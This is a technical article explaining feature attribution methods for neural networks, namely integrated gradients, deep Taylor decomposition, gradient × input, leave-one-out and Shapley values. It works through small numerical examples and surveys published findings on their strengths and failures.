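# Integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition: attributing a neural network's prediction to its inputs

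## The linear model, its root point, and why one gradient fails in a deep network

In explainable artificial intelligence, feature attribution methods divide a trained model's output among the features of a single input. If an image classifier gives a photograph a high score for "boat", an attribution assigns each pixel a number for how much it contributed to that score. Software usually draws these numbers as a heatmap over the photograph. In a medical model the features may be laboratory values, and in a language model the words of a sentence. People can use attributions to find models that are right for the wrong reasons. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a competition-winning classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the pictures.

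Integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition, two of the best-known attribution methods for neural networks, both generalise a formula that is exact for linear models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, and *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) proposed deep Taylor decomposition. The linear formula's failures in deep networks explain why both methods are designed as they are.

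Integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition are post-hoc methods, which explain the predictions of a finished model that its makers chose for accuracy. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) contrasts these with ante-hoc methods, in which the designer picks a model structure before training so that explanations are easy to extract. The paper sorts post-hoc attribution methods into three families. Removal-based methods delete features, run the model again and record the change in output. One example is the Shapley value, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing a gain among players. Gradient-based methods use the derivatives of the output with respect to the features, either at one point or, in integrated gradients, along a path. Backward-propagation methods pass the output back through the network to the inputs, using a rule at each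 layer to divide it.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The gradient of the output f at an input x is the vector of partial derivatives, each of which is the rate at which f changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

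### The linear formula

A linear model multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i, adds up the products and adds a bias b:

f(x) = w·x + b

In a classifier the sign of f decides the class, and its size measures the evidence. It is tempting to credit feature i with w_i x_i and stop there. But the bias belongs to no feature, so the credits add up to f(x) − b. Letzgus and colleagues remove the bias with a root point, an input r at which f(r) = 0. Since w·r + b = 0, the bias equals −w·r, and substitution gives

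f(x) = w·x − w·r = Σ w_i (x_i − r_i)

The output is now a sum with one term per feature, and each term can serve as that feature's score:

R_i = w_i (x_i − r_i)

A feature scores high when it differs from its value at the root point and the output depends on it. If either condition fails, the score is zero.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that when a classifier's threshold is zero, its roots, the inputs where its output is zero, are the inputs of maximal uncertainty. Scores relative to a root therefore account for what moved the prediction away from uncertainty. Zero has no such meaning for a predicted house price, so the comparison needs a different reference value, such as a usual price.

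A linear model with weights 2 and 1 and a bias of −4 computes f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2 − 4. At the input (3, 2) the output is 4. The point (2, 0) is a root, and relative to it the scores are 2·(3 − 2) = 2 and 1·(2 − 0) = 2. At the input (1, 5) the output is 3, and the same root gives scores of −2 and 5. The first score is negative because x1 is now below its value at the root, which lowers the output.

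Sensitivity analysis, an older technique, uses only the derivatives. For a linear model these are the weights, here 2 and 1 at every input, so the technique ranks the first feature above the second even at (1, 5), where the first feature lowered the output. A common variant squares the derivatives. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, so they decompose a local variation of the function rather than its value. Applied to a car detector, the technique shows which pixels, if changed, would make the image more or less like a car, but not why the network detected a car.

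Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this distinction against physics. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three coupled equations that are the standard toy model of chaos. They then computed reference values for sensitivity and attribution from the equations, independently of the network. The method families measured distinct quantities rather than approximating one true explanation with varying accuracy. Good forecasts also did not guarantee good explanations. The network reached an R² of 0.9999, but its sensitivities and attributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best.

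The scores w_i (x_i − r_i) add up exactly to f(x). This property is conservation, also called completeness or efficiency. The input can also be compared with a point that is not a root. Sundararajan and colleagues call the comparison point the baseline and use it to model the absence of whatever the features express, for instance with an all-black image. Conservation then requires the scores to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. A root point is a baseline whose output is zero. In the example, the origin is a baseline but not a root, since f(0, 0) = −4. The scores against it are 6 and 2, which add up to 8 = 4 − (−4).

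Conservation alone barely constrains the scores. Montavon and colleagues note in the 2015 paper that one could satisfy it by giving every pixel an equal share of the output or by giving all of it to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves the output of a linear model but gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count as evidence against it. They find it more plausible to start from the products w_i x_i and spread the bias evenly. At (3, 2), this subtracts 2 from each of the products 6 and 2, leaving scores of 4 and 0. Choosing the root point (1, 2), where the output is zero, gives the same scores, so spreading the bias evenly still amounts to choosing a root.

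### A network with two inputs

The smallest network that shows what happens next comes from an appendix of Sundararajan and colleagues:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1), the inner ReLUs leave both numbers unchanged, and the outer ReLU takes 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1. When both inputs are positive and x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1, the function equals x1 − x2 − 1, and its gradient is (1, −1).

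Such a patch is called a linear region. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) defines the linear region of an input as all points that have the same gradient as the input and can be reached from it without crossing a point where the gradient differs. Every ReLU network divides its input space into such regions. Inside each region the network is a linear model, so the root-point formula still applies, with the gradient in place of the weights.

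We still need to find a root. The output is positive everywhere inside the region around (3, 1), so the usable roots lie on its edge, the line x1 = x2 + 1. The gradient jumps there from (1, −1) to (0, 0). Using the gradient from the flat side would make every score zero, so we use the one from the active side, where the output is positive. A few roots on that line give the following scores.

| Root point | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
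|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 9) | −7 | 8 | 1 |

In general, the root (1 + s, s) gives the scores 2 − s and s − 1, which sum to 1 for every s ≥ 0. Conservation holds on every row, so it cannot be used to choose between them, and none of the rows is a mistake. The root (2, 1) keeps x2 fixed and lowers x1 until the output is zero, so x1 gets the whole score. The root (3, 2) keeps x1 fixed and raises x2 until the output is zero, so x2 gets the whole score for its low value.

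Choosing the root requires a further principle. Montavon and colleagues illustrate theirs in the 2015 paper with a photograph of a building. A good root is the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky untouched, which removes what the model detected and changes as little else as possible. Mathematically, they choose the root nearest the input, here (2.5, 1.5), which splits the credit evenly. For a continuously differentiable function, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as the step from root to input, so no score is negative.

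A drawback of using the nearest root is that, in the linear model, each feature's share of the output depends only on the weights, as it does in sensitivity analysis with squared derivatives. Feature i receives the share w_i² / Σ w_j², and only the total varies from one input to the next. With weights 2 and 1, the first feature receives four fifths of the output at every input. At (1, 5) it scores 2.4 out of 3, although the comparison with (2, 0) gave it −2.

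### Gradient × input and saturation

Gradient × input skips the search for a root and multiplies each feature by the output's derivative with respect to that feature, evaluated at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point because people who work with linear models routinely inspect the products of coefficients and feature values, and the gradient is a deep network's natural counterpart to those coefficients.

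At (3, 1) the method gives scores of 3·1 = 3 and 1·(−1) = −1. They add up to 2, but the output is 1, because the products leave out the bias of −1. The scores also don't add up to the change in output from the origin, which is 1 because f(0, 0) = 0.

Gradient × input conserves the output exactly in a ReLU network without biases, because scaling the input by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Montavon and colleagues use this scaling property in the 2017 tutorial to show that the origin acts as a root in the limit. For a small positive ε, the point ε·x lies in the same linear region as x, and its output tends to zero with ε. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write that gradient × input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear, but it also satisfies completeness for bias-free ReLU networks. Samek and colleagues, in the chapter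 on convolutional and recurrent networks, object that the origin usually lies far from the input and so produces spurious negative scores.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, any method that satisfies conservation and two further axioms returns gradient × input plus a remainder. The remainder comes from the model's curvature and is zero when the model is linear. These methods therefore share gradient × input as a baseline and can differ only in how they treat the curvature.

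A more serious failure can occur with only one input and one neuron. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1 and is flat after that. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The only feature must have caused the whole rise, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives the feature a score of zero. This is called saturation, because the feature has already had its full effect on the output. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, saturation in practice causes gradients to concentrate on irrelevant features.

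The gradient at the input misses the effect altogether, but evaluating it at the root also gives the wrong score. The function's only root is x = 0, where the slope is 1, so the root-point formula gives 1·(2 − 0) = 2. This is twice the actual rise because the formula applies that slope all the way to x = 2, even though the function is flat above x = 1. The linear region containing the input 2 consists of the numbers above 1. The output is 1 throughout this region and at its edge, so neither contains a root.

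### Expanding a whole network once

The root-point formula is a special case of the first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its value and gradient there:

f(x) = f(r) + Σ ∂f/∂x_i(r) · (x_i − r_i) + ε

When r is a root, f(r) is zero and the terms of the sum are the scores. The remainder ε is the error of the linear approximation. Many of its terms involve several features at once, so there is no obvious way to divide them among the features.

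This expansion works for mildly nonlinear models. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a two-layer network that predicts the compressive strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. For one sample, the scores attribute the low predicted strength to little cement and a below-average age, partly offset by a high quantity of blast furnace slag. An engineer could check that explanation against experience. But the expansion is useless near the origin for a function as simple as x1·x2, an example from the chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks. Both derivatives at the origin are zero, so both features score zero and the remainder contains the entire output.

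ReLU networks have no curvature inside a linear region, so the remainder is zero there. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the root must lie in the same region as the input. The error has no bound outside that region, because the gradient in another region may differ substantially. The saturated neuron above shows that this condition can be impossible to meet. Large networks have further obstacles, and Sixt and Landgraf collect three from the earlier literature.

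A root near the input can be an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change the model's output drastically. Samek and colleagues attribute such examples partly to the number of pixels, 224 × 224 = 50,176 in the image networks they discuss, across which many tiny effects add up. If a linear model gives each pixel a weight of 0.02 or −0.02, moving every pixel by 0.001 against the sign of its weight lowers the output by about 1. That may be enough to reach a root, though nobody could see the difference. Relative to that root, every pixel scores 0.00002, so the scores add up to the output but don't show which pixels matter most.

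Finding a root is itself hard. The nearest root minimises the distance to the input subject to f(r) = 0, and finding it for a network takes an iterative procedure that evaluates the model or its gradient at each step. The problem is also non-convex, so the search may stop at a poor solution or find none. Even the two-input network has a non-convex set of roots, since (1, −5) and (6, 5) are both roots but the output at their midpoint, (3.5, 0), is 2.5.

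Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest-root expansion in the 2015 paper on a network with a single hidden layer of 400 neurons. The input was a pair of handwritten digits side by side, and they trained the network to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. They accepted as a root the nearest point at which the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the correct digit, but the scores left out a large fraction of the output. The loose definition of a root can explain a loss of at most a tenth of the output, so the rest must come from the expansion's remainder. Sensitivity analysis did worse in another way, giving considerable scores to the empty border of the image. This network was shallow and its task easy, and the expansion has more regions to cross in a deeper network.

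Depth also makes the gradient noisy. As layers accumulate, the gradient resembles white noise from one input to the next, even where the output varies smoothly, an effect called shattered gradients. In their review, Samek and colleagues demonstrate it on VGG-16, a widely used 16-layer image network, by feeding it consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell and tracking the output for "barbell". The gradient changed much faster than the prediction did, so an explanation that relies on the gradient at one frame is noisy too. Newer training methods have not solved the problem. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) still starts from it and traces it to standard training objectives, which do not constrain input gradients.

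Averaging the gradient over many randomly perturbed copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, reduces the noise. But Sarpong and Commey observe that the averaged gradient typically doesn't conserve the output.

Sixt and Landgraf suspect that the tiny linear regions of a deep network are a more general cause of the listed difficulties. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth in the worst case, and their small size means that any valid root must lie close to the input. Samek and colleagues add in their review that some neurons respond to only a few inputs while others respond to many, so a prediction mixes local and global effects, and no single linear expansion can capture the transition between them. Integrated gradients address this by collecting gradients from all the regions between a baseline and the input. Deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately rather than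 the whole network, since a single ReLU neuron has only two linear pieces.

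## Removing features and measuring the change

Removal-based methods only delete features and re-run the model. They need no gradients, so they work on any model you can run, including decision trees and models whose internals are secret. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* that 26 published methods work this way. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the changes.

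Most models accept only complete inputs, so a removed feature has to be replaced with something. The simplest method substitutes a fixed value, such as zero, a grey pixel or the feature's average. Marginal replacement copies the missing features from randomly chosen training examples and averages the model's outputs. Conditional replacement does the same but uses only values that plausibly occur with the remaining features. For images, some methods blur the region or fill it in with a generative model. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring doesn't fully remove a feature, since a large object such as a mountain remains visible.

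The quantity measured is usually the model's prediction, such as the score for one class. It can also be the model's error, in which case a feature scores high if it makes the prediction more accurate.

Once these two choices are fixed, every subset S of the features has a value v(S), the output when the model receives the features in S and replacements for the rest. In the two-input example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at the input (3, 1), replacing removed features with zero gives four values:

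- with neither feature, f(0, 0) = 0
- with x1 alone, f(3, 0) = 2
- with x2 alone, f(0, 1) = 0
- with both, f(3, 1) = 1

The remaining choice is how to turn these values into one score per feature.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes a single feature, notes the drop in output, and restores the feature before removing the next. If N is the set of all features, the score of feature i is

R_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

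Image researchers call leave-one-out "occlusion" and often slide a grey square across the picture instead of deleting single pixels. In the example, x1 scores 1 − 0 = 1 and x2 scores 1 − 2 = −1. The signs make sense because x1 raises the output and x2 lowers it. But leave-one-out does not conserve the output, since the scores add up to 0 while the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the origin.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) rewrites the leave-one-out score in a way that explains the gap. If the removed feature is set to zero, its score equals its value times the average derivative as that feature alone moves from zero to its value. When x1 rises from 0 to 3 and x2 stays at 1, the slope is 0 up to x1 = 2 and 1 after that. The average slope is 1/3, so the score is 3 · 1/3 = 1. This averaging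 solves the saturation problem for a single input. For the neuron 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the input now gets its full score of 1. With several inputs, however, each feature moves along its own line while the others stay at their final values, and the changes along these separate lines need not add up to the total change.

The scores can sum to more or less than the output. For the product x1·x2 at (1, 1), removing either feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the sum is twice the output. For max(x1, x2) at the same input, removing either feature changes nothing because the other still supplies the output, so both score 0. Such redundancy is common in images, where neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Removing pixels in groups helps, but the result then depends on how they are grouped. Ancona and colleagues occluded an image with grey squares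 of several sizes, and the heatmap centred on the main subject only when the squares were large.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value accounts for interactions by measuring each feature's effect in combination with every subset of the other features. If we add the features one at a time, each addition changes the output by some amount. A feature's score is the average of its change over all possible orders, of which the example has only two.

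| Order of arrival | Change when x1 arrives | Change when x2 arrives |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| x2, then x1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The scores (1.5, −0.5) must add up to the output, 1, because in each order the changes add up to the total change in output between having no features and having all of them. Leave-one-out uses only the change from the last feature added in each order, so its scores may not add up to that total.

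With d features, many orders put the same set S ahead of feature i, and collecting them gives the usual formula:

R_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule satisfying four axioms. Efficiency, or conservation, requires the scores to add up to v(N) minus the value with no features. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither. Linearity requires that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The null player axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes a set's value.

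Sarpong and Commey outline why these axioms allow only one set of scores. A simple value function equals 1 when every member of some group of features is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside the group are null players and get zero, while those inside are interchangeable and share the 1 equally. Every value function that is zero when no features are present can be written as a weighted sum of these simple functions in exactly one way, so linearity fixes all the scores. The example is 2 times the function for x1 alone, minus the function for x1 and x2 together. The first part gives x1 a score of 2, and the second subtracts 0.5 from each feature, leaving x1 with 1.5 and x2 with −0.5.

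This proof also shows that the axioms include a judgement about how to divide a joint effect. The joint effect of −1 occurs because x2 suppresses what x1 contributes, so one could reasonably assign all of it to x2, giving scores of 2 and −1. Symmetry rules that out because the two features play the same role in the joint term.

### The cost of testing every subset

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per feature, plus one for the original input. Even that is slow for images, and Ancona and colleagues cite one such method that could take hours for a single image. The Shapley value needs the model's output for all 2^d subsets of d features, which is over a million runs for 20 features. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 features for most problems.

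TreeSHAP, an algorithm for collections of decision trees, uses the trees' branching structure to compute exact Shapley values in time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Neural networks have no such general shortcut. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that exact computation is intractable for several kinds of network, even with a single fixed replacement value for each feature. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that, for networks with binary weights and activations, the problem stays hard at constant depth but becomes tractable when both the width and the sparsity are fixed.

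In practice, people therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample. One way is to draw random arrival orders and average the changes. The estimate is correct on average, but its typical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP, the most popular alternative, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which features are present, with the heaviest weights on very small and very large subsets. If the sample contained every subset, the fitted coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. Each run of the model contributes to the scores of all features, which is an advantage over comparing pairs of subsets.

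Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replace KernelSHAP's linear function with decision trees, whose exact Shapley values take little computation, and then use sampling to correct for the trees' errors. The method's error was up to 11 times lower than that of sampling orders and up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. The gain depends on having enough runs to fit the trees, and with very few runs KernelSHAP was more accurate.

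Sampling error can change which features an explanation ranks highest. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained a confident loan refusal twice, using the same trained model and the same applicant. The first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. An applicant trying to improve her chances would get different advice from each. Three of the study's four datasets had only 8 or 10 features, few enough for KernelSHAP's budget to cover every subset. The variation there came from the random sample of 100 training examples that supplied the replacement values. Repeating the calculation to check its stability also takes a lot of computing time, since explaining 9,000 inputs in a single configuration took about 24 hours on one graphics processor,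 or roughly ten seconds per explanation.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing a feature can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with squares blacked out or a patient record that combines one person's age with another's blood values. The model still produces an output, but nothing in training made that output meaningful. Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example with the function x1·x2, on data where x1 and x2 are always equal. Setting either feature to zero at (1, 1) requires the function's output at (0, 1) or (1, 0), inputs that never occur in the data.

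Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the harm in a medical image model. The model correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Across many scans, the errors tended towards "healthy". A removal-based method would attribute that shift to the patches, although the masking caused it. A developer can also exploit this weakness to conceal a model's use of race or gender, by building the model to appear unbiased on such artificial inputs.

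One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs as well. Sridhar and colleagues instead applied a linear correction to the model's outputs, which takes less computation, and fitted it so that predictions on masked inputs agree with those on the originals. The correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did, though retraining worked better on the brain scans. A model's built-in handling of missing values could increase the bias, as it did for a tree-based model on two medical datasets. A drawback of the correction is that the attribution scores then apply to the corrected model, which differs slightly from the one that made the prediction.

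Conditional replacement keeps inputs realistic but can give credit to features the model ignores. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, while in the data the two are always equal and average zero. Knowing x2 then reveals x1, so the expected output given x2 alone is already the full output, and the Shapley value gives each feature half the credit. The null player axiom doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the value function v and not the model f. Marginal replacement would give x2 zero, but it evaluates the model on inputs where x1 and x2 differ, which never occur in the data. Researchers describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

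### How much the replacement changes the answer

The Shapley axioms take v as given, so they cannot determine which replacement to use. In the two-input example, suppose the removed features take the value 2 instead of 0. The output is then 0 for every subset except the full one, where it is still 1, so each feature scores 0.5. The second feature's score changes from −0.5 to 0.5 because its value of 1 is above 0 but below 2.

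Differences of this kind can be large in real models. *From Abstract to Actionable* (Xu, Chau and Burden, 2025) used seven versions of the Shapley value to explain a model of house prices in King County, Washington. For one house of 1,360 square feet, the reduction in predicted price attributed to its size was $97,000 with marginal replacement and $316,000 with conditional replacement. A plausible reason is that small houses also tend to be modest in other respects, and conditional replacement attributes some of the effect of those other features to size. Using a summary of typical houses as a shortcut, instead of the full training data, also changed which of the compared features was most important, from the building's quality grade to its size.

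These comparisons can mix the effect of how a missing feature is defined with errors in estimating the scores. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, separated the two by using the same estimation procedure for eight definitions. The results still differed. Definitions based on marginal replacement gave similar rankings, but setting features to zero did not align with the definitions that draw on data. No definition was best on every measure. The researchers also showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, over 3,735 case reviews. No definition made the participants' decisions more accurate, but several made the participants more confident. They found the explanations based on zeros among the most confusing. The models used tabular data, so the ranking of definitions may not carry over to images or text. In images, the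 choice of replacement can also affect tests that grade heatmaps by deleting pixels. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), switching the replacement from a blur to the average colour changed the order in which the methods ranked.

### Avoiding the repeated runs

Gradient-based and backward-propagation methods avoid most of this computation. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), they typically need a single backward pass, which makes them practical for images with tens of thousands of pixels. However, they need access to the model's internals, whereas a removal-based method needs only its outputs. They also require that derivatives exist or that the layers have suitable propagation rules.

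A leave-one-out score of −1 means that the output rose by 1 when someone removed the feature, and anyone can repeat the test. Scores from a backward pass lack this direct link to an experiment, and Ancona and colleagues observe that they are hard to relate to any particular change in output. Backward propagation can work from the neuron values at the original input alone, so it need not evaluate masked inputs, but its scores then depend on the rules for dividing relevance at each layer.

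Integrated gradients also evaluate the model at artificial inputs, which are points on the line from the baseline to the input, but the number of evaluations depends on how finely one divides the line, not on the number of features. Letzgus and colleagues warn that this line covers only a small part of the input space, so the scores can miss behaviour that the Shapley value would capture by testing other combinations of features.

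## Integrated gradients: summing gradients along a path

In a linear model, the score w_i (x_i − r_i) multiplies the change in a feature by a fixed weight. In a deep network, the gradient replaces the weight, but it changes from the baseline to the input. Integrated gradients therefore use the average gradient along the straight line between them. This average includes effects that level off before the line reaches the input, so the method avoids saturation.

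### The formula and the proof of conservation

Let x' be the baseline and x the input. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x' + α(x − x') moves from one to the other, and every feature covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

R_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) dα

The integral is the average of the derivative along the line. In a linear model the derivative is w_i everywhere, so the score is w_i (x_i − x'_i). This is the root-point formula when the baseline is a root.

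To prove conservation, let g(α) = f(x' + α(x − x')) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

g'(α) = Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α(x − x')) · (x_i − x'_i)

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the scores sum to g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x'). This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, and it holds for every path between the same two endpoints. A path method replaces the constant x_i − x'_i with the rate at which feature i changes along the path, and its scores have the same sum.

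ReLU networks have kinks, where the gradient jumps. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require only that f is continuous and that the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous have measure zero, meaning they fill no volume. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this condition. Crossing a kink at a single point doesn't affect the integral along a line. But a line can also run along a kink, as the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) does for |x1 − x2|, and then the gradient doesn't exist anywhere on it.

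### The saturated neuron and the two-input network

For the saturated neuron f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, so the score is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the rise in output. Gradient × input gave 0, and the root-point formula gave 2.

Saturation is common in real networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) reports an experiment that scaled the brightness of thirty photographs from zero to full and recorded the score that GoogleNet, a 22-layer image classifier, gave to its top class. The score levelled off for every photograph, and for most at about a fifth of full brightness. For one photograph of a camera, the gradient at full brightness was largest to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the camera's score slightly,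 from 0.9938 to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on them. At low brightness, where the score was still rising, the largest gradients were on the camera itself.

The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) outputs ReLU(2α − 1) at each point (3α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). On the first half of the line the output and the gradient are zero, and on the second half the gradient is (1, −1). The average gradient is (0.5, −0.5), so the scores are 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 · (−0.5) = −0.5, which add up to the output of 1 at (3, 1).

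The line enters the active region at (1.5, 0.5), which is a root, and the gradient is constant from there on. Integrated gradients therefore give the same scores as the root-point formula with that root. Here the baseline and the path together determine the root. A path that raises x1 first and then x2 enters the region at (1, 0) and gives the scores (2, −1). A path that raises x2 first enters at (2, 1) and gives (1, 0).

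The Shapley value is the average of these last two results, (1.5, −0.5), which matches integrated gradients here only by coincidence. At the input (3, 0.5), integrated gradients give (1.8, −0.3) and the Shapley value is (1.75, −0.25).

If the line starts from the baseline (2, 1) instead, it stays in the active region. Only x1 changes, increasing by 1, and the gradient is (1, −1) throughout, so the scores are (1, 0), as in the linear root-point formula. The two methods agree whenever the baseline is a root on the edge of the input's linear region and the line from the baseline to the input stays inside that region.

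### Computing the integral

Software approximates the integral by a Riemann sum, which evaluates the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages the results:

R_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i (x' + (k/m)(x − x')), for k = 1, …, m

Each point needs one forward and one backward pass, and a graphics processor can run many points at once. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the integral, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because it was strongly nonlinear. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the difference in output, and to use more steps if they don't.

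The two-input network shows how a coarse sum introduces error. With baseline (0, 0), the output is active on exactly half of the line, but the sum approximates this fraction by the share of sample points where the output is active.

| Steps | Share of points in the active region | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
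| 21 | 11/21 | 1.57 | −0.52 | 1.05 |
| exact | 1/2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A single step gives gradient × input. For any odd number of steps m, the sum is 1 + 1/m, so it takes 21 steps to come within 5 per cent of the exact answer. Even numbers of steps happen to give the exact answer because one sample point falls on the kink, where software conventionally sets the slope of a ReLU to zero.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in this check equals the numerical error of the summed path integral. The check can understate the errors of individual features, since errors of opposite sign cancel. With five steps, the attribution for x1 is 0.3 too high and the one for x2 is 0.1 too low, so the sum is off by only 0.2.

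Spacing the points unevenly can reduce the number of steps needed. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error. The bound is a sum over the intervals, and each interval contributes half its squared width times the integrand's rate of change there. To reduce the bound, the paper's algorithm packs points closely where the gradient changes fast and spreads them out elsewhere. The derivation assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in a ReLU network it changes in jumps.

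### What the first users found

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to several networks, including one that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the rim of each spot and negative inside it, which suggests that the network relied on the boundaries.

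Another network predicted what type of answer a question about a table called for, such as a number or a date. The highest-scoring words mostly matched rules that people had already written, such as "how many" for a number. They also included "total number", which could serve as a new rule, and "charles", which the network wrongly treated as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

The most convincing case came from chemistry. In a network that predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so all atoms of one type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. They could therefore confirm the attributions from the network's design, whereas the retinal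 heatmap was only plausible.

### Noise collected along the path

Heatmaps from integrated gradients often have high scores scattered over the background. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) trace part of this noise to the straight-line path. They found that the gradient's length was an order of magnitude larger than the rate at which the output changes along the line. In one example, the output had almost stopped changing by α = 0.3, but the gradient stayed large all the way to the input.

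This is possible because the output's rate of change is a sum over all pixels, in which large positive and negative terms can cancel. Conservation therefore holds at every step even if the individual terms are mostly noise. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that gradients at different points on the line tend to correlate, so irrelevant pixels accumulate scores. If the noise were independent from step to step, averaging along the line would remove most of it.

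Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, show a similar effect with only two features. They trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. Its output was nearly constant except at a steep boundary between the classes. For some points, the line from the baseline ran mostly through this steep region, and one feature received a large positive score and the other a large negative one. Other points with almost the same output had much smaller scores.

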